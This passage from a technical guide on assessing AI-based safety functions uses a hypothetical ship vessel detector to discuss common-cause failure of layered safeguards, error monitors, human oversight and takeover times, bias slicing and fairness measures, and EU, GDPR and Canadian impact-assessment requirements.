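| Detector misses the vessel | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.00975 |
| Monitor fails to catch a miss | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.101 |
| Officer fails to catch a miss | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.101 |

Multiplying the three averages gives about 0.0001, or one unnoticed vessel in 10,000 encounters. This is wrong, because the layers fail together in fog. The correct method is to multiply the rates for each kind of weather and then take the average:

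$$P = 0.95 \times 0.005 \times 0.08^2 + 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.50^2 \approx 0.0013$$

The true figure is about 1.3 in 1,000, or 13 times worse. Fog causes about 98% of these failures, although it is present in only 5% of the encounters. This figure may still be too low, because the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently within each kind of weather, yet a small grey boat in fog is harder for all of them to detect than a large red one.

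Engineers call the failure of several layers for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*. The possibility of such failures changes which improvements are worth making. If the company makes the monitor ten times better in clear weather, the overall risk falls by only 2%. If it adds a fourth layer with the same weakness in fog, the risk falls by half, although a calculation from the averages would give a tenfold reduction. But if the fourth layer is a radar comparison that fails to catch 8% of misses in any weather, the risk falls to about 1 in 10,000, the level the company thought it had with three layers. This calculation assumes that the officer is not already relying on the same radar.

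The best evidence on whether layers fail independently comes from testing each layer on the cases the others missed. In the example, the monitor fails in 10% of all encounters but in 30% of those where the detector missed a vessel, because about half of those misses happen in fog. When both have failed, the officer fails in 44% of cases. Multiplying 0.00975 by these two conditional rates gives the correct 1.3 in 1,000.

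Such cases are rare. At the rates in the table, about 50 of the 1,000 night encounters a year in the 20-ship trial would be in fog, and the detector would miss about five of those. To collect more of them, the company would have to seek out foggy routes or recreate the encounters in a simulator. It can also list everything the layers share, such as a camera, a power supply, training data or a tired officer, then disable or degrade these one at a time to see which layers fail.

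A statement that different teams developed the layers is weaker evidence that the layers fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification and ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, and neural networks trained on similar images may likewise fail on the same inputs.

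### How well do monitors recognise failures?

Dario and colleagues tested their three types of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made an error on 20% of the test images. The table gives the share of these errors that each monitor caught and the share of all images it rejected, both calculated from the published results.

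| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 21% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so catching almost half is only a small improvement. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the permitted conditions even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

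They then degraded the images artificially. In the heaviest fog, the out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors together caught 97% of the errors but also rejected nearly all the correct results. This in effect switched the network off, which may be the right response to heavy fog. Light fog was riskier because the monitors caught only 48% of the errors, close to the 50% assumed for the vessel detector. With a medium frosted-glass blur, perhaps the closest match to salt on a lens, the network was wrong on 39% of the images and the two monitors caught only 29% of its errors.

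Heavy random noise in the images also caused a common-cause failure in the experiment. The network was wrong on 82% of the noisy images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor, which uses the network's own internal values, caught only 6% of these errors. The out-of-distribution monitor, which measures image properties such as brightness and the number of edges, caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. Cameras produce more noise in the dark, so a ship's monitor should not depend entirely on the detector's internal values.

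Novelty is often a poor guide to errors because a detector can miss something in a familiar scene. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor on cases where a detector had failed to find people. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects the image if they do not match. They tested it on 2,693 everyday photographs and compared it with three existing methods that detect novelty.

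The measure was the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%. The novelty methods scored between 52% and 54%, and the new monitor scored 93%. The detector found 64.3% of the people without a monitor and 84.5% in the images that the new monitor accepted, so the share of people missed fell by 57%. In images with rain, snow or fog, that share fell by only 16%.

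These results leave out the people in the rejected images, who are safe only if someone else looks for them. The paper's conclusion is also too favourable. It gives a detection rate of 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but in the paper's results the average over six unfamiliar types of image, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, was 34.2%. The monitor also has to run a second large model beside the detector, and the researchers have not measured the resulting delay. The IET warns more generally that AI makes a safety system more complex, which can harm its integrity, and a monitor that is itself a neural network adds to this problem.

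Both experiments suggest that the invented figure of 0.08 for clear weather is optimistic. If the vessel detector's monitor caught only half of the detector's misses, whatever the weather, the overall risk would rise only from 1.3 to 1.4 in 1,000, because most of that risk comes from fog. But the risk in clear weather would be about six times higher.

### How well do people supervise?

People tend to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

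Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way.

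An officer on watch is an expert with a strong interest in avoiding a collision, so this is encouraging. But it is easier to review a suggestion on a screen than to notice, after hours of correct warnings, that one is missing. In a large survey of seafarers about autonomous ships, reported in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), one respondent complained that "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". This is one person's opinion, but if crews do rely on alarms this way, a boat that the system misses would be dangerous.

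Even an officer who responds to an alarm needs time to understand the situation. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Christensen and colleagues describe an experiment with 32 people, some navigators and some gamers. After watching one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, participants had to take control within 20 or 60 seconds. Each did this twice, once when the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and once when they had to detect it themselves. Participants did worse with three vessels than with one, and the time available affected the outcome. The paper also cites results from highly automated inland vessels, where taking over can be expected to require more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations.

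Taking control takes longer if the person is not already on the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 ship's captains about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to get there and understand the situation, and some needed as many as ten. If the officer on the sample ship called the captain about a boat 1.7 nautical miles away, the captain would have about one of the four minutes left to act.

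The captains also found the officer's handover more helpful than the bridge's alarms and messages. In the 37 most stressful cases, they rated the handover fully effective 27 times and the alarms and messages 18 times. They judged the alarms ineffective in 11 cases. The survey is small and relies on memory, and captains may overestimate how quickly they respond. Even so, it is a reason to design a warning that shows where the boat is and how soon it will arrive, instead of only sounding a buzzer.

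### What an override test leaves unmeasured

Bureau Veritas grades both the automation of a system and its human oversight. Automation runs from A0, where people do everything, to A4, where the system acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. At A1 the system gives analyses or recommendations, at A2 it acts with the operator's approval, and at A3 it acts without approval but always informs the operator. The grades of oversight are as follows:

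| Grade | Does a person monitor the system? | When does a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| H1, human-in-the-loop | Yes, and also starts each action | In real time |
| H2, human-on-the-loop | Yes | In real time |
| H3, human-out-of-the-loop | No | In real time, after an alert |
| H4, human-behind-the-loop | No | After the event |

The name of H3 is misleading because "out of the loop" usually describes a system that acts without any human intervention, but at H3 a person can still step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses three different terms: a person *in* the loop approves each decision, one *on* the loop watches for exceptions, and one *over* the loop sets goals and reviews overall performance. A company should therefore state the definition of a grade beside its name. It should also check its grades against the definitions, because mistakes occur even in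 the note's own examples. One assigns A0 and H4 to a task in which an operator verifies each recommendation before changing a maintenance schedule, although A1 and H1 would fit better.

The vessel detector is A1 and nominally H1, since it only gives warnings and the officer decides whether to turn. But if the officer looks up only when an alarm sounds, the actual grade is H3. An officer at H3 can dismiss a false alarm but cannot compensate for a boat the detector misses, because no alarm sounds.

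Bureau Veritas recommends that operators be able to halt, shut down or override a system at any time, and that the deployer test this. In its sample report, testers follow a script and interrupt the system during simulated tasks. The controls respond in 0.78 seconds on average and 0.95 at most, within the required one second, and every intervention succeeds. The sample report doesn't give the number of interventions. If there were 30, the failure rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three.

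The test is worth doing because a stop button that does not work is dangerous, but the tester presses the button at a scripted time. In service, an officer must first notice that something is wrong, understand it and choose a response, and the ship must have time to turn. This can take minutes, so a button that responds in 0.78 seconds instead of 0.95 makes no practical difference. The test is almost irrelevant to the vessel detector, because the officer can override a warning by ignoring it, and the danger lies in the detector failing to give one.

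A more useful test would measure whether officers notice when the detector misses a boat. The company could have each officer stand a full watch in a simulator, make the detector miss one boat without warning, and record how far away the boat is when the officer reacts. At a closing speed of 25 knots, an officer who notices it at 0.8 nautical miles has less than two minutes to avoid it. Some watches should contain no failure, so that the company can also count needless interventions. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends simulator tests of remote operators that include degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers.

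Officers in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they will probably be more alert than on an ordinary night at sea. Twenty simulator trials are also too few to confirm the company's figure of one miss in 500 for radar and officer together. If that figure were right, the chance of at least one miss in 20 trials would be only 4%, so a single miss would be a good reason to doubt it.

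## How is bias assessed in an engineering system?

Engineers assess bias by grouping test results by condition or by the people affected, and checking whether the system does systematically worse for some groups than others. Suppose the vessel detector finds 97% of the vessels in daylight images and 80% of those in night images. If a tenth of the test images were taken at night, its overall recall is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.953. On a ship that spends half its hours in darkness, recall falls to 0.885. These figures count vessels in single images, not whole encounters as in the hazard log.

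### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimator's average result and the true value. The figure of 0.953 is a biased estimate for this ship, 0.068 too high. Coverage bias is a fault in the model, which detects fewer boats at night because its training data contained few night images. Unfair bias concerns the people the errors harm.

The remedies differ too. If the provider adds night images only to the test set, the estimate becomes correct, but the detector misses as many boats as before.

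Bureau Veritas switches between these meanings of "bias" without saying so. The glossary of NI692 defines bias as a systematic difference in treatment that may lead to "unfair or unbalanced outcomes". The chapter on bias assessment describes systematic deviations caused by unbalanced datasets or rare operating scenarios, which is coverage bias. The chapter on data collection also includes selective reporting and misleading rounding, which distort estimates. In a list of model parameters, "bias" means only a constant that a neural network adds to a sum.

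A company could therefore fill in the whole document with statistics about boats without considering the people on board. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 international technical report on bias, avoids this problem by defining bias to cover objects as well as people and groups. Under NI692, the simplest solution is to label each entry with the kind of bias it describes.

Some systematic differences are harmless, as the note acknowledges. A detector that lists near vessels before distant ones treats them differently on purpose.

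### When gaps in the data affect particular people

Coverage bias and unfair bias coincide when a rare condition in the data applies mostly to one group of people. In many fishing grounds, the poorest fishers use the smallest boats, often with weak lights. Many of these boats do not have to carry the radio transponders that supply one of the note's sample datasets, so they are largely missing from such data. This shortage of small vessels is a coverage bias, and it is also unfair because it makes ships more likely to run down these fishers than to hit a yacht with bright lights.

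*PMMA* (2026) introduces a dataset of pedestrians with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and notes that few public datasets distinguish them from other pedestrians. Without this distinction, a developer cannot measure how often a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users.

Missing labels hide differences between groups. *InsightBoard* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing subsets of data, includes a pilot sample of driving data in which 2,883 people had light skin, 847 had dark skin and 6,614 had no known skin tone. A comparison by skin tone would leave out almost two thirds of the people. Those left out probably appear small, blurred or badly lit in the images, so a detector is also most likely to miss them. Datasets built for fairness tests have gaps as well. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to sort the faces in several datasets on a ten-step skin tone scale, and none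 of the datasets contained many people from the darker half.

Unfair bias can also arise when the system detects every pedestrian. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested the driving decisions of language models and vision-language models. How often the models stopped for a pedestrian varied with the person's gender, ethnicity, age, disability and skin tone, among other things. One model, Qwen-2.5-VL, stopped more often for people with lighter skin, which matches studies of human drivers in the United States. The tests used still images and text commands, so a real car might behave differently. Still, the results show that testing the detector alone is not enough if another model decides how to respond to the people it detects.

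### Choosing and measuring slices

The first slices of the test data come from the operational design domain. If the domain includes operation by day and night, in rain, and at any distance up to two miles, each of these conditions needs its own result. Other slices come from the groups of people affected, such as people in small fishing boats or, for a car, children and wheelchair users.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) sorts pedestrian images into slices using simple measurements. Average brightness and the share of dark pixels identify night images, the height of the bounding box around a person identifies small or distant pedestrians, and low sharpness identifies motion blur. Software can sort thousands of images this way, but the measurements are approximate. Software may class a floodlit harbour at midnight as day, so the provider should compare the result with the time and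 position of each image.

For each slice, the provider then calculates recall and the false alarm rate, with a confidence interval. Suppose that 400 of the detector's 5,000 test images (8%) contain one vessel each. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples than the usual approximation, and assume that the vessels are independent.

| Slice | Vessels | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
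|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 360 | 349 | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Night | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Night, small vessel | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.86 |
| Night, small vessel, rain | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 to 1.00 |

The difference between day and night is clear even with only 40 night vessels. The result for small vessels at night, the slice where deaths are expected according to the hazard log, is almost useless, and the perfect score in the last row comes from only two boats.

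Combining conditions quickly divides any test set into small groups. Two kinds of light, three of weather, three sizes of vessel and three distances make 54 combinations, with about seven vessels in each. Even if all the intervals were accurate, two or three of the 54 would miss the true value by chance, so a provider that searches the whole table will find some differences that are not real.

It is better to choose the slices before the test, starting from the hazard log, and to collect extra data for the most dangerous ones. The provider can check the remaining conditions one or two at a time. If a slice is still too small, the assessor should report that the detector's performance there is unknown. Reporting "no significant difference" would be misleading, because a test with eight boats would rarely detect even a large difference.

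### Finding the cause

The detector may score low at night because it was trained on too few night images, or because the camera's pictures are too noisy in the dark for any model. The provider can find out which by training the model on a quarter, then half, then all of the night images and comparing recall each time. If recall is still rising when all the images are used, more images will probably help. If it has levelled off, the money is better spent on another camera.

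A detector can miss people in a common group more often than people in a rarer one. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. About three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors' miss rate was on average 4.9 percentage points higher for them than for pedestrians with bent elbows. Because people with straight elbows are already the majority in the data, collecting more examples of them seems an unlikely remedy.

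To check whether size explained the differences, the researchers also repeated the analysis with only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, and every difference stayed in the same direction. For the vessel detector, the same check would compare fishing boats and yachts that fill the same number of pixels.

### Unequal detection of pedestrians and patients

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on age, gender and skin tone. The study tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. Annotators had labelled 20,115 people in the images by age and 16,070 by gender. The skin tone labels covered 3,513 people, all in one American dataset. The table gives the average share of people the detectors missed.

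| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gap between men and women appeared only at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men, so an average over all hours would have hidden it.

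The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, and three of the detectors missed people with light skin more often. In 2019, Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern had found that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin, in images from the same American collection. The two studies used different detectors and different selections of images, so neither result shows how a particular car would perform.

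The night-time figures for children come from only 71 children. One detector, YOLOX, missed 55% of them, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 66%. The whole interval is far above the 18% miss rate for adults, but it is too wide to tell whether the gap between children and adults grows after dark, as the averages suggest.

The study may also understate the danger to children, because Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured. They suspect that children's smaller size in the image causes much of the gap. A dataset paper on thermal cameras, *Descriptor* (2026), supports this. At 50 metres, the distance at which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian, a child one metre tall is only about 12 to 23 pixels tall in the image, depending on the camera. Many children at that distance would have been too small to be labelled.

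Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that posture and position also affect detection. On average, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people who appeared to be walking. They missed people viewed from the side, who are often crossing the road, 6.3 points more often than people viewed from behind. When part of the lower body was hidden, as when someone steps out from behind a parked car, the miss rate rose by about 21 points.

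Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, are a well-known medical example of bias. In 2020, after the device had been in routine use for decades, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with blood tests in American hospitals. Among patients with an apparently acceptable reading of 92 to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Such a bias can arise without machine learning, but a model that takes these readings as input would inherit it, and a test that used the same readings as the correct answers would not reveal it.

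### Which fairness measure suits a safety function?

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and three are useful here:

- *Equal detection rates*: the system finds the same share of real people or vessels in each group.
- *Equal false alarm rates*: where nothing is present, the system raises an alarm equally often for each group.
- *Calibration*: a given confidence score means the same thing in each group, so outputs with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

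Equal detection rates fit a safety function best, because the people the system misses are the ones in danger. But a small gap is a poor goal by itself. Of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults, 12.7 points, but missed 50% of the children. A company that chose by gap alone would pick it over Faster R-CNN, which had a gap of 20.8 points but missed 26% of the children. The company should first require a minimum detection rate in every slice, such as 98%, and compare gaps only among the detectors that meet it.

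False alarm rates often can't be compared between groups of people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that when a detector draws a box around a shadow, there is no person whose age or gender could be recorded. Face recognition is different because a false match affects a real person, and *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) warns that high false match rates can lead to wrongful identification of people in some groups. The vessel detector's provider can still compare false alarms between conditions, such as day and night.

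Calibration matters whenever the software uses one confidence threshold in all conditions. If a score of 0.8 is reliable by day but overconfident at night, the same threshold produces different risks.

In general, a system cannot satisfy all three measures at once. Suppose the detector finds 98% of vessels and gives a false alarm in 1% of empty images, both by day and at night. If 8% of the day images and 2% of the night images contain a vessel, about 89% of daytime warnings are correct but only 67% of those at night. Warnings are less reliable at night, despite equal detection and false alarm rates, because fewer images contain a vessel. This difference is usually acceptable for a safety function, provided that the officer knows about it.

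Reviewers should also check how a company calculated its gaps. Both pedestrian studies use a measure called equal opportunity difference, but Li and colleagues subtract detection rates, while Khoshkdahan and colleagues subtract miss rates. A group that is detected less often therefore has a negative figure in the first study (−20.14% for children) and a positive one in the second (+6.8% for people with their legs together).

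Statistical significance can mislead as well, since with nearly 200,000 pedestrians even a trivial gap is significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore add an effect size, Cohen's *h*, for two miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|$$

They treat a Cohen's *h* of 0.2 or more as a medium to high impact for posture. The vessel detector's miss rates of 20% at night and 3% by day give an *h* of 0.58. But *h* is a poor guide to rare and serious failures. Miss rates of 2% for one group and 1% for another give an *h* of only 0.08, although people in the first group are twice as likely to be missed.

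### Fairness hazard analysis

Some unfairness begins before a system produces any output to compare across data slices. Fairness hazard analysis (FHA) adapts the methods of safety engineering to look for it. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps. First, analysts draw the process with all its people and software. Second, they look for possible sources of unfair treatment at each stage. Third, they rate each hazard's impact and likelihood and trace how it could affect later decisions. Fourth, they propose a change to the process for each hazard. They record intentional and justified differences in treatment with an impact of "none".

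The researchers applied FHA to recruitment at a machinery manufacturer and a university. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the steps and other elements in its process, and 14 at the university, affecting about 17%. Many had nothing to do with AI, such as job descriptions written to suit a preferred candidate and reviewers who tire after many applications. One new hazard was that candidates may have an advantage if they prepare with the same language model that the employer uses to write its interview questions.

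The two analysts worked separately and often disagreed about where the hazards were. Their lists shared only 7 of the 15 hazards identified at the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 at the university. A method that biologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. At the manufacturer, one analyst found 9 hazards and the other 13, with 7 in common, so the estimated total is 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17. The same calculation for the university also gives about 17. Each combined list may lack two or three hazards, and probably more, because the method assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find.

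Three human resources practitioners judged the hazards relevant and most of the proposed changes appropriate. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since nobody checked whether the changes made recruitment fairer. Broccia and colleagues also say they did not calibrate the ratings of impact and likelihood.

Nobody in the study applied FHA to a safety system, but the method would transfer easily. For the vessel detector, an analyst would ask who decided which ships carry the cameras, whether the people who label images are paid per image and therefore skip faint boats, and whether the specification excludes vessels under ten metres. If it does, the detector could pass every test while missing most fishing boats. The overlap between the analysts' results is a good reason for at least two people to do the analysis separately, one of whom knows the fishing grounds.

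### Corrections and their costs

The most direct way to correct coverage bias is to collect more data, but this requires sailing through fishing grounds at night. Although artificially darkened daytime images are cheaper, they lack the lights that boats show at night, so a model trained on them may learn to detect boats by their dark hulls rather than their lights.

*Reweighting* makes each rare image count for more in training, and oversampling has a similar effect by repeating rare images. If a tenth of the training images were taken at night, each must count nine times as much as a day image for night and day to have equal influence. This takes almost no extra effort, but it adds no new images of boats. The model may memorise the few it has, and a wrong label on a night image also counts nine times as much.

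The sample model in NI692 uses class weighting "to address imbalance", but the same table lists reduced accuracy in low light as a limitation. Class weighting gives more influence to rare kinds of object, such as yachts, so it would not be expected to correct poor accuracy at night. For that, the provider would have to weight the images by lighting.

Setting a different confidence threshold for each condition does not require retraining the model. Suppose a lower threshold at night raises recall from 0.80 to 0.90 but increases false alarms from one to four an hour. Over a four-hour watch, the officer gets 16 false alarms instead of 4. The software must also reliably detect when it is dark, including at dusk. Different thresholds for groups of people would be much more troubling, because a car would have to classify pedestrians by skin tone before applying a threshold.

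*Narrowing the operational design domain* is the honest choice when the other corrections fail. For example, the company could switch the detector off at night, but that is when the officer needs it most.

After any correction, the provider has to retest every slice on new data, because improving one can harm another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared a general detector with a version they had trained further on pedestrian images. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the gap for people with their legs together shrank from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people viewed from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5. The paper correctly concludes that the extra training reduced most of the biases, but the wider gap for side views may disadvantage people crossing the road.

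### Sensitive personal data under Article 4a

To test whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company needs to know which people belong to which group. EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of such sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in 2026, allows a provider of a high-risk system to use them for finding and correcting bias if this is strictly necessary. The provider must meet six conditions:

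- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict the reuse of the data, with up-to-date security and measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
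- Its records explain why the sensitive data were necessary and other data would not do.

Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may also use sensitive data under these conditions if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

Two of the conditions make a reviewer's work harder. If no other party may access the original data, an independent assessor apparently cannot rerun the test on them. Once the provider has deleted the data, it cannot use them to check the next version of the model. The provider should therefore keep the counts and results for every slice, which need not identify anyone.

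The article is not among the few provisions of the AI Act that apply directly to high-risk systems in cars, machinery, aircraft and marine equipment, so a carmaker that wants to test its pedestrian detector by ethnic origin or disability must apparently find another legal basis for using that data. Age and gender are not sensitive data in this legal sense, so the carmaker can examine the detector's large performance gap for children under the ordinary rules for personal data. The vessel detector's provider needs no personal data, because it can define its slices by the size and lights of a boat.

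### The evidence in a bias assessment

Bureau Veritas asks for an entry for each *identified* bias, so a company that doesn't look for biases can submit an almost empty document. Even the sample in its note lists the potential biases in live data from a ship's sensors as "None identified", without saying what anyone looked for. A useful assessment therefore also lists the slices of the data that the company tested without finding a problem, and those it could not judge.

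NI692 lists the deployer, the operator and data labellers as examples of people to notify. It does not mention the fishers, even though they could tell the provider which lights their boats carry and where they fish at night. The table shows a complete entry for the vessel detector, with invented details.

| Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of bias | Coverage bias; also unfair, because small-scale fishers own most of the affected boats |
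| Slices and reasons | Light, weather and distance, from the operational design domain; vessel size, from the hazard log |
| Measures and reasons | Recall, because missed boats cause collisions; false alarms per hour, because crews may mute the alarm |
| Results with counts | Day 349 of 360; night 32 of 40; small vessels at night 5 of 8 |
| Cause and test of it | Few night images; recall was still rising when the provider had used all of them |
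| Consequence | Hazard H-07, a collision with a fishing boat |
| Correction and cost | New night images from fishing grounds, £60,000 |
| Test after correction | All slices again, on voyages that the provider did not use for training |
| No problem found | Distance, by day |
| Could not judge | Small vessels at night in rain, with only two in the test |
| People notified | Shipping company, officers, image labellers, local fishers' association |

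## What does an impact assessment add?

An impact assessment covers the effects of a system that works as intended, as well as those of failure and misuse. Suppose the vessel detector reports every boat for a year. Officers who have never had to correct it may look out of the window less and become worse at spotting boats in the dark. The detector also correctly leaves whales unmarked, since they are not vessels, and an officer who relies on the screen may not notice one. Analysts who only list the ways the detector can fail could overlook both effects, because neither is a malfunction.

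Tan and colleagues describe two further differences. Impact assessments cover positive as well as negative consequences, and they can examine existing projects as well as planned ones, whereas risk assessments concentrate on what could go wrong in a planned project. The two still overlap, since both should cover a collision, for example.

### The fields in NI692

Bureau Veritas asks for one entry for each intended use and each foreseeable misuse. The entries should cover effects on individuals and society, including effects on the environment, human rights and psychological well-being. The five fields in each entry are impacts (such as a violation of privacy), causes (such as a lack of transparency), consequences (such as a loss of trust), mitigation layers (such as plans for managing failures) and, if possible, severity (low, medium or high).

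The note does not clearly distinguish impacts from consequences. A company could use the impacts field to record what changes, and the consequences field to record who is affected and what follows. The impact assessment has no field for benefits, so a reader cannot weigh the harm against them. It also has no field for the people consulted, although the bias assessment at least lists those notified. The note does not include a sample impact assessment.

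### ISO/IEC 42005

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) is international guidance for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Before the assessment, the organisation decides when to assess, what to include and who is responsible. It also sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and scales for rating impacts. It then carries out the assessment, analyses and records the results, submits them for approval, and monitors and reviews them.

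It makes sense for a company to set the scales before it sees the results, because otherwise it can define "high" so that none of the results qualify.

The finished document describes the system, its data and models, the place of use and the interested parties. The description of the place of use includes the languages spoken there, which matter on a ship whose crew come from several countries. The document then sets out benefits and harms, possible failures and misuse, and the measures planned in response. One annex contains a template, and another explains how to align the assessment with others the organisation has to do.

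### The data protection impact assessment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to do a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to cause a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Bureau Veritas lists "implementing new technologies" as one trigger, but using a new technology requires an assessment only when that high risk is likely.

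The organisation first describes what it will do with the data and why. It then assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates for the people concerned, and which measures would reduce those risks. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts, and the authority can prohibit it.

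The necessity question is useful for the vessel detector because its camera also films crew members at work on the foredeck. The software needs only the live picture to warn the officer, but the provider would like to keep the images for retraining. In NI692's sample dataset, the operator keeps live data, including camera images, for 12 months. The company would have to explain why it needs to keep the images that long and why the provider cannot mask the foredeck first.

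NI692 mentions this assessment among confidentiality measures, next to encryption. This could lead a company to think that privacy only means keeping outsiders away from the data, but encryption doesn't protect a sailor's privacy from an employer who watches the recordings.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, if they use a system listed in Annex III. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

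Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendments kept this exemption. A city that uses AI as a safety component in traffic control therefore does not have to do the assessment. Article 27 also does not cover products that are high-risk under Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, because it refers only to Annex III. Together, these limits exclude most safety-critical engineering, including the vessel detector.

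Even a traffic system that works perfectly determines which streets get the queues and exhaust fumes. One can defend the exemption by arguing that the main danger from faulty infrastructure is physical and that other rules cover it, but this argument doesn't address the effects of systems that work as intended.

A deployer that is covered must provide six items:

1. The processes in which it will use the system.
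2. The period and frequency of use.
3. The kinds of people and groups likely to be affected.
4. The specific risks of harm to them.
5. The arrangements for human oversight.
6. The measures it will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

The deployer can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes key elements for a model template, which companies not covered by Article 27 could also use.

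The deployer notifies the authority but does not need its approval. None of the six items requires the deployer to consult the people affected, although the Act's recitals suggest involving them where appropriate.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. A vessel detector makes no such decision, so it would be exempt even on a government ship. The assessment is still worth studying because it is a questionnaire that turns answers into a score.

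The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
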